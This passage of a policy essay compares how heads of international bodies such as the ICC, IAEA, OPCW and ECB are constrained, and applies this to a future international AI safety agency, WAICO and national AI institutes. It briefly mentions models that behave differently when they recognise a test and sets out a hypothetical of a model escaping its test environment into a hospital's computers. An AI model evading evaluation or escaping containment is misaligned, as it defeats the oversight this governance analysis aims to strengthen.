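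Part of the disagreement may be about the standard of proof. The UN disciplines staff on "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that misconduct is highly probable. The tribunal that hears the court's employment disputes requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder to meet when only two people were present. Laucci says the investigators do not seem to have adapted their work to the stricter standard.

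The Assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 states, voted 15 to 4 to continue anyway. In June it found that Khan had committed serious misconduct and suspended him, and on 24 July 82 of the 125 members voted to remove him. PBS's *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reported that members had never before removed a chief prosecutor. Laucci adds that the vote took place in New York, where American sanctions prevented Khan from appearing.

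Khan's defenders think this was political, because he had sought the arrest warrant for Netanyahu. In *Process on trial*, Mwende (2026) collects objections from lawyers and African and Palestinian organisations that diplomats had overruled judges. The other side also has a good case. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, stresses in its *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings* that the judges' advice was never binding. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, argued that the judges had little to rule on because the investigators had avoided making findings.

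This doesn't show whether the Assembly reached the right result, but the procedure had a clear defect. Khan's lawyers asked for a hearing at which judges could question witnesses, but never got one. The judges assessed two people's accounts using only documents, and then a committee of diplomats assessed the same documents and disagreed with the judges. The Assembly had also adopted the panel's rules in December 2025, when the investigation was nearly over, so each side could suspect the other of shaping them.

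The voting rule also mattered. Removing a prosecutor takes 63 votes, a majority of all members. Removing a judge takes 84 votes, two-thirds of all members, and a recommendation from two-thirds of the other judges. A judge with 82 votes against him would have kept the job. The higher threshold protects judges from a campaign by one powerful state, but it also lets 42 members keep an abusive judge in office by not voting.

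An AI agency could avoid much of this by appointing a small panel of judges before any case arises. Complaints about the head would go directly to an outside investigator, and the head would step aside on full pay as soon as the panel found sufficient indications of misconduct. The panel would question witnesses and decide the facts on clear and convincing evidence within a fixed period, such as six months. The agency's members would then vote only on whether those facts justify removal, which would require two-thirds of votes cast and a minimum turnout. The weaker standard of proof makes a false accusation somewhat more dangerous to an honest head. But the penalty is the loss of a job, not prison, and a hearing before judges protects better against lies than a very high standard applied to documents.

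### Money that members cannot easily withdraw

The European Central Bank earns money from its own operations, so governments cannot cut off its funding as they can with an agency that depends on dues. The European Space Agency's convention provides some of the same protection without that independent income. Members set the level of resources for five years at a time and settle the next five-year level towards the end of the third year, so a government that dislikes a decision cannot respond by cutting the following year's budget. But every member has to agree to the five-year level, which puts the member that wants to spend least in the strongest position.

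A fixed figure does not make members pay, either. The United States left the WHO without paying two years of dues that members had already agreed. Organisations usually respond to arrears by suspending the debtor's vote. According to the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*, 11 members of the criminal court were subject to this penalty at the meeting that removed Khan, although they could ask for a waiver. Losing a vote matters little to a government that is ready to leave. A reserve worth a year's spending, paid in by members when they join, would protect the work better, because the agency would have a year to replace any money a member withheld.

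A cap on earmarked money addresses a different threat, that donors will decide what the agency does by funding only some of its programmes. US law has long capped American contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria at a third of the total. Congress wanted other donors to pay more, but the limit also stops one government from supplying most of the money.

A badly written cap on earmarked money can make it more damaging when a member withholds dues. Suppose an agency receives 60 million in dues and 40 million in earmarked money, which may make up at most 40% of its income. If a large member withholds 20 million in dues, the agency can accept only 26.7 million in earmarked money, so it loses 33.3 million in all. Calculating the cap from the dues members owe, rather than the dues they pay, avoids the additional loss.

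Secure funding can also let waste continue, so members should be able to cut the budget halfway through the funding period by a two-thirds vote, after an outside audit. They should not be able to single out the inspection budget for cuts.

### Reports and inspections that do not depend on the head

A head can help a government by not passing on what the inspectors found. The IAEA's statute forbids this by requiring that the director general "shall thereupon transmit the report" of any non-compliance to the Board. The rule is weak because someone has to decide whether the facts amount to non-compliance. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea, a well-connected member, in non-compliance.

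The duty is better based on facts that need no such judgment. An AI agency's inspectors could be required to report when a company refused access for more than ten days, or when a model scored above an agreed threshold on a test of dangerous ability. The head would send every such report to the board and the state concerned at the same time. Some reports would be trivial, so the head should be free to attach a note explaining why. This would let the members correct false alarms without giving anyone the power to withhold a report.

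The chemical weapons treaty also takes much of the choice of inspection sites away from the director-general. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals usable as weapons, such as phosgene, are open to inspection. The secretariat must choose among them at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant, so a state cannot easily accuse the director-general of singling it out.

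Fixed triggers have failed in two ways. A lack of money can prevent the inspections they require, as happened in 2001 when the OPCW carried out fewer inspections than planned. The inspected party can also predict where inspectors will look. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s, and an AI company could do so by training a model just below a size threshold.

For these reasons, the head should keep some inspections to use freely, as with the 20 in the earlier example. The chemical weapons treaty has a good check on abuse of that freedom. When a member requests a short-notice challenge inspection, the 41-state Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote against it. An AI agency could apply the same rule to inspections that the head orders.

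### Publication before political review

Once a report reaches a board, governments can delay or soften what the public learns. IAEA safeguards reports are confidential unless the Board releases them, though journalists usually obtain the ones on Iran within hours. By contrast, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires the country that investigates a crash to publish its final report, within a year if possible. If the report takes longer, the country must issue a statement on each anniversary of the crash. Governments still break these rules. China had not published a final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner when its regulator refused in 2025 to release information, citing national security.

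The secretariat of an AI agency should publish the findings on a fixed date, before the board discusses them. The ECB has a similar duty for less sensitive material. It must publish a financial statement every week and a report on its activities at least every quarter, so nobody can infer anything from the timing. A test report on a frontier model might contain instructions that would help someone build a weapon. The agency would have to remove them, and a head could misuse that power to hide an embarrassing result. A small group of outside scientists with access to the full report should therefore confirm that each cut was necessary.

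The obligation should cover only technical findings. A head who wants to say what governments ought to do, as ElBaradei did on Iran in 2007, can do so in a speech.

### Auditors and staff who disagree

Many of these rules assume that someone inside will notice when a head breaks them. The United Nations has protected staff who report wrongdoing since 2005, at least on paper. James Wasserstrom, an official at the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption there in 2007 and then lost his post. A UN tribunal found in his favour in 2012. Two years later the appeals tribunal overturned the judgment, holding that the UN Ethics Office's conclusions were only recommendations, which staff could not challenge.

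Staff in Khan's office were in a similar position. After the judges' decision made his return possible, some wrote to the Assembly to express serious concerns. One senior staff member told reporters that "people are deeply afraid" of retaliation, according to AP's *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*. The staff member spoke anonymously because they had no permission to speak to the press.

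Safeguards are more convincing when the head has no part in running them. The auditor and the ethics officer should report to the board, serve terms that do not coincide with the head's, and be ineligible for other jobs in the agency. Researchers at the Blavatnik School of Government recommended in 2015 that heads disclose their assets and conflicts of interest, and the auditor could check those disclosures.

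Staff need a separate way to dispute technical findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion", which managers must refer to a review panel. An AI agency could go further and print signed dissents in its reports, so that a head who softened a finding would have to publish the inspector's objection beside it. Staff can also use dissents to please their own governments, so the outside scientists who check the cuts should be able to reply.

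### More than one head

Sharing the office among several people makes it harder to capture, provided they decide by majority. The ECB's executive board has six members with one vote each, and the president's vote decides a tie. The Soviet Union's 1960 proposal for three secretaries-general would instead have let each block the others.

Suppose that a powerful state has a 20% chance of controlling any one member of the leadership, and that these chances are independent:

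| Leadership | Chance that the state can force a decision | Chance that it can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 20% | 20% |
| Three, deciding by majority | 10% | 10% |
| Five, deciding by majority | 6% | 6% |
| Three, each with a veto | 1% | 49% |

Mutual vetoes would be the worst choice for an agency whose main risk is silence. Majority voting among three members halves the danger, but only if different governments appoint them or their appointments fall in different years. If one deal fills all three posts at once, the state may control all of them or none, and the danger returns to 20%.

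Such bargains are common. When Mario Draghi became president of the ECB in 2011, its board had two Italians and nobody from France. Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, the other Italian, had a legally secure seat until 2013, but he left early under pressure from governments, and a Frenchman replaced him. Staggered terms help by filling one seat at a time, but they did not prevent this bargain.

Shared leadership also makes misconduct easier to handle. The ECB's board can ask the Court to retire a board member, and the others can keep working while the judges decide. At the criminal court, Khan's two deputies ran his office from May 2025, so the states could take more than a year to decide without closing the office. But several heads take longer to decide than one, and voters and journalists find it harder to hold a committee responsible for a mistake. An AI agency could limit the delay by requiring a majority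 for budgets and senior appointments while letting any two of five members issue a public warning. The other three could publish their disagreement the same day.

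## How would the head of an AI body differ from the heads studied so far?

No one has yet headed an international AI safety agency, so the closest comparisons are existing AI bodies. Only one of them, China's new organisation in Shanghai, will have member states, dues and a secretariat like the organisations in the earlier sections.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. By 9 November it had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China was the first to do so, after its legislature voted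 to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council, where the member states decide. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. In a commentary on the agreement, Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and a single vote with three. Both figures are one too low. The quorum for 29 members is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes. With three members the quorum is two, and both would have to vote in favour.

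A small minority of members could decide, but only if others abstain, as many did when the chemical weapons watchdog dismissed Bustani. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If only 26 attend and all of them vote, a decision takes 18 votes. If ten of them abstain, it takes 11, or 29% of the membership.

Magliveras describes how the Council elects its chairperson, but mentions no rule on who appoints the head of the Secretariat, how long the head serves, or on what grounds members could dismiss the head. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership. If the agreement itself leaves these questions open, the Council will have to answer them while choosing the first head.

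The head of WAICO would have a broad mandate to spread access to AI, match countries that need the technology with those that supply it, align technical standards and address risks. A head could spend nearly the whole budget on either training courses or safety testing without breaking the agreement. So far China has put help for developing countries first. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly looks like a container for things China already does with individual countries.

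China would probably limit the head more than the mandate would. It founded WAICO, hosts it and is the only member whose companies make leading models. WAICO may also accept money from companies if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes, and the obvious corporate donors are Chinese. Blablová notes that, in some studies, leading Chinese models could be prompted to break their safety rules more easily than Western ones, and that WAICO could encourage stricter testing. Publishing such a comparison would embarrass China, so whether WAICO ever does so will be a fair test of the head's independence.

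### Two scientific panels and their chairs

The General Assembly set up the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel writes an annual summary that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments can question the co-chairs about the summary but do not approve its text.

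The International AI Safety Report has a single chair. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, governments agreed to produce the report. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. About 100 experts contribute. Around 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. Unlike governments at the climate panel, these advisers have no power to approve the text. Bengio published the 2026 edition although the American government declined to endorse it.

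The first full edition shows what a chair can do when AI advances faster than the organisation can report on it. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on hard reasoning problems. Bengio added a note in his own name, saying that progress might stay fast or even speed up. In 2025 he also issued two shorter updates between the annual editions. A chair who thought the risks exaggerated could have left o3 for the next edition, a year later, without breaking any rule.

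Bengio's freedom depends on the British government, which provides his support staff through its own AI institute. No treaty obliges it to continue.

### The American centre and the British institute

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute inside its Commerce Department in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported fears of layoffs there. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

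In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at the AI company Anthropic, as director and dropped him within days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and sources told the Washington Post that this was why he was dropped, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director.

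The centre's work changed a lot in the same months. In May it agreed to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's directives. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had been renamed again, and two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

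Hardly any of this tracked who was director. Testing expanded within weeks of Fall's arrival, but as part of a wider turn towards safety in the White House. Publication stopped while he was in office and had not resumed more than three months after he left. The most drastic American decision about a model that year came from Lutnick, whose export controls led Anthropic to take down two models in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. In October President Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

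Burns's removal is some evidence that a director's views do matter, since the White House would otherwise have had little reason to care where he had worked. But it may just have disliked what the appointment would signal.

The UK's institute also follows its ministers. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. But its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, and it has kept publishing, including a long December 2025 report on trends in frontier models. No statute protects either institute, so the difference comes from what the two governments wanted, and a future British government could do what the American one did.

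### How far national bodies are a guide

A national institute answers to one government. In the five-member model, this corresponds to a board with one member, where only that member's preferred figure survives, whoever the head is. The head of an international body would answer to many governments that disagree, so evidence from the American centre probably understates how much freedom that head would have.

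The centre is a better guide to dealing with the companies, because its testing agreements are voluntary and its staff need the companies' help to test a model before release. An international agency would depend on the companies in the same way. It would also rely on the national institutes, which already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. When a government stops its institute from publishing, the agency loses one of the few sources it could use to check a company's claims.

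### What would widen the head's discretion

The first reason to expect the head of an AI body to have wide discretion is that AI develops quickly. The IAEA's Board normally meets five times a year. If an AI agency's board did the same, and five companies each released three major models a year, an average of three models would come out between meetings, and the head would have to decide how long to test each one, and for what. The statute would also become outdated quickly. If it defined a frontier model by the computing power used in training, a more efficient method could put dangerous models below the threshold within a year or two, and the head would have to decide whether to keep ignoring them until the members amended the statute.

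A vague mandate adds to this, since "AI safety" can mean stopping terrorists from making pathogens, keeping models under human control, or preventing unfair decisions about loans. The American and British governments both changed their institutes' purposes partly by renaming them. The head of an international body could make a similar change just by choosing which tests to build first.

Test results also leave more room for judgement than nuclear inspectors' measurements. A laboratory that analyses plutonium should get much the same answer whoever runs the agency. But if testers fail to make a model help with a bioweapon, they may not have tried hard enough, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A team with eight weeks and good tools will find abilities that a team with one week misses. A head who allows eight weeks for testing biological risks and one week for loss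 of control will therefore probably find more danger in biology.

Few governments could check the body's work. On a board of 35 states, perhaps five would have the experts and computers to repeat a difficult test. The rest would depend on the secretariat's summary. SESEC makes a similar point about WAICO, most of whose members have limited technical capabilities.

However, findings that members cannot check are easier to dismiss. ElBaradei could tell the Security Council why the Niger letters were not authentic, and other governments could examine them. The head of an AI agency might know that a model could help a novice make a pathogen but be unable to publish the proof, because it would show others how to make one. A government that wanted to protect its own AI company could then call the finding speculative.

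### What would narrow it

There are few leading AI companies, and nearly all of them are in two countries. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 states, so most of its work continued when Iran shut inspectors out. Suppose an AI agency tests 15 models a year, ten American and five Chinese. If the United States stopped cooperating, the agency would immediately lose two-thirds of its work. Its head could not risk many quarrels with Washington, even with the votes of two-thirds of the other members.

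Secrecy would both strengthen and constrain the head of an AI body. Companies guard the details of their models from competitors, and governments increasingly treat the most capable models as matters of national security. A head who alone sees the full results has more power over what the ordinary members learn, but confidentiality agreements with the companies would limit what the head could say in public. Unless those agreements let the agency publish its conclusions, the companies would effectively have a say in what it could warn the public about.

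The agency would also have to recruit from the companies it oversees. It could not match their salaries, so many of its staff would probably arrive on loan or leave for industry after a few years. Burns had the right knowledge because he had worked at Anthropic, which is also reportedly why he lost the post. An international head would face that problem with every senior appointment, since each candidate's former employer would have rivals and the backing of at least one government.

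Companies may also offer to oversee themselves. Under the American plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). If that organisation wrote and ran the tests, the head of an international body would receive the results without having chosen what to test.

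These conditions suggest that a head would have a lot of say over which dangers the agency studies and much less over which companies it confronts. A head who cared most about runaway models could probably assign a third of the testers to them within two years, because few members would know enough to object. But that head would struggle to inspect an American laboratory that did not want inspectors.

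### Likely influence in each kind of body

The ratings in this table are judgements, based on the record of other organisations and the conditions above.

| Kind of body | What the head can decide | Main limit | Likely influence on priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Questions, lead authors, tone, timing | Governments may ignore it | High over the text, low over what follows |
| Standard setter | Order of drafting, who gets help first | Members and companies must agree | Low to moderate |
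| Verification agency | Length of tests, wording, when to go to the board | Access to a few companies | Moderate, and the most dependent on the charter |
| Joint laboratory | Research agenda, who sees results | The states that supply the chips | High |

A panel's chair would probably matter more in AI than at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where replacing Watson with Pachauri did not soften the assessments. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, added a note on OpenAI's o3 model within weeks, without needing any government's approval. Whether a chair could also play down new evidence is untested, and the other experts could protest publicly if one tried.

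The head of a standard setter has less influence, somewhat like the WTO's director-general, because members adopt the standards and companies supply most of the people who understand them. The pace of AI development gives the head slightly more influence. If a standard takes three years to negotiate, companies will meanwhile follow whatever interim guidance the secretariat publishes, which needs less consent. WAICO belongs mostly in this group, although its head may have more say over training and aid than over standards.

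The head's influence would vary most at a verification agency. A head with firm rights of access could resemble Blix in 1993, with evidence that members have to take seriously, but one with access only by agreement would resemble Fall, who ran technical meetings while others made the decisions.

The joint laboratory gets the highest rating because its head would direct the research. CERN's history is a reason for some caution, though. Carlo Rubbia, its director-general from 1989 to 1993, campaigned for the Large Hadron Collider, but the member states approved it only in December 1994, under his successor. A director can make one project the obvious next step, but the members still decide whether to pay for it. An AI laboratory would cost far more, and the one or two states that supplied most of the computing power would probably insist on choosing its head.

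### A laboratory incident, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, an agency has a 35-member board, and one powerful member state pays a quarter of its dues. A company in that state is testing an unreleased model when the model gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a hospital in another country. The engineers notice after six hours and stop the test, but they cannot tell whether copies of the model are still running elsewhere. The only full record is in the company's logs, which its servers overwrite after 72 hours.

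Under the weak charter, companies choose whether to report incidents, inspectors need the state's consent, and the state comments on reports before anyone else sees them. The head hopes for a second term. Under the protected charter, the head serves a single term, and companies must keep their logs and report incidents within 24 hours. An inspection follows any serious incident unless three-quarters of the board (27 members) vote against it within 12 hours.

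| Time | Weak charter | Protected charter |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The company tells only its own government | The company tells its government and must keep the logs |
| Hour 14 | An engineer tips off the agency. *Head decides* whether to ask about it in writing or by telephone | The tip goes into a register that the head cannot edit |
| Hour 24 | The state asks for a week to hold its own inquiry. *Head decides* whether to wait or tell the board | The company reports a "fault during a test" to all members. *Head decides* whether it was a serious incident |
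| Hour 30 | Newspapers report trouble at the hospital. *Head decides* whether to warn other countries | *Head decides* whether to warn other countries |
| Hour 36 | The state's inquiry continues | The board's time to stop the inspection runs out |
| Hour 48 | The state's inquiry continues | Inspectors arrive and copy the logs |
| Hour 72 | The servers overwrite the logs | Inspectors study their copy |
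| Day 30 | The state wants the company's name removed. *Head decides* whether to remove it | The agency publishes its findings |

The decision at hour 14 is the most important one under the weak charter, because a written request to keep the logs leaves a record and a telephone call does not. The request does not bind the company, but other members can later ask what happened to it, which makes deleting the logs more embarrassing. If the head waits a week for the state's inquiry, the logs will be gone, and even a bold decision on day 30 cannot recover them.

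Under the protected charter, the head's main decision comes at hour 24, because the company may have chosen its wording to keep the incident below the level that triggers an inspection. Allowing for the board's 12 hours and a 12-hour journey, the head has until hour 48 to overrule that wording.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the person matters. Under the weak charter, suppose a cautious head writes to the company in time in 30% of such cases and a bold one in 90%, and that the state then lets inspectors see the logs a third of the time. The agency gets the logs in 10% of cases under the cautious head and 30% under the bold one. Under the protected charter, suppose the company describes the incident honestly in 70% of cases, and that in the rest the cautious head overrules the company 50% of the time and the bold one 90%. The agency then gets the logs in 85% of cases under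 the cautious head and 97% under the bold one.

Changing the head makes a difference of 20 percentage points under the weak charter and 12 under the protected one. A cautious head with good rules does far better than a bold one with bad rules. But no charter can force a state to grant entry. If the state refuses one time in five regardless of the rules, the figures under the protected charter fall to 68% and about 78%.

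The warning at hour 30 is the only decision both heads face. If copies of the model are running elsewhere, they could spread further with every hour of delay, and a warning would let other governments start searching their own networks. If there are no copies, a warning would frighten hospitals around the world and anger the state that pays a quarter of the budget. The protected charter helps a little, because the head has the company's report as well as the engineer's tip, and has no second term to lose. But the inspectors do not reach the logs until hour 48, so the head has to act on a guess for the first 18 hours after the newspapers report the story.
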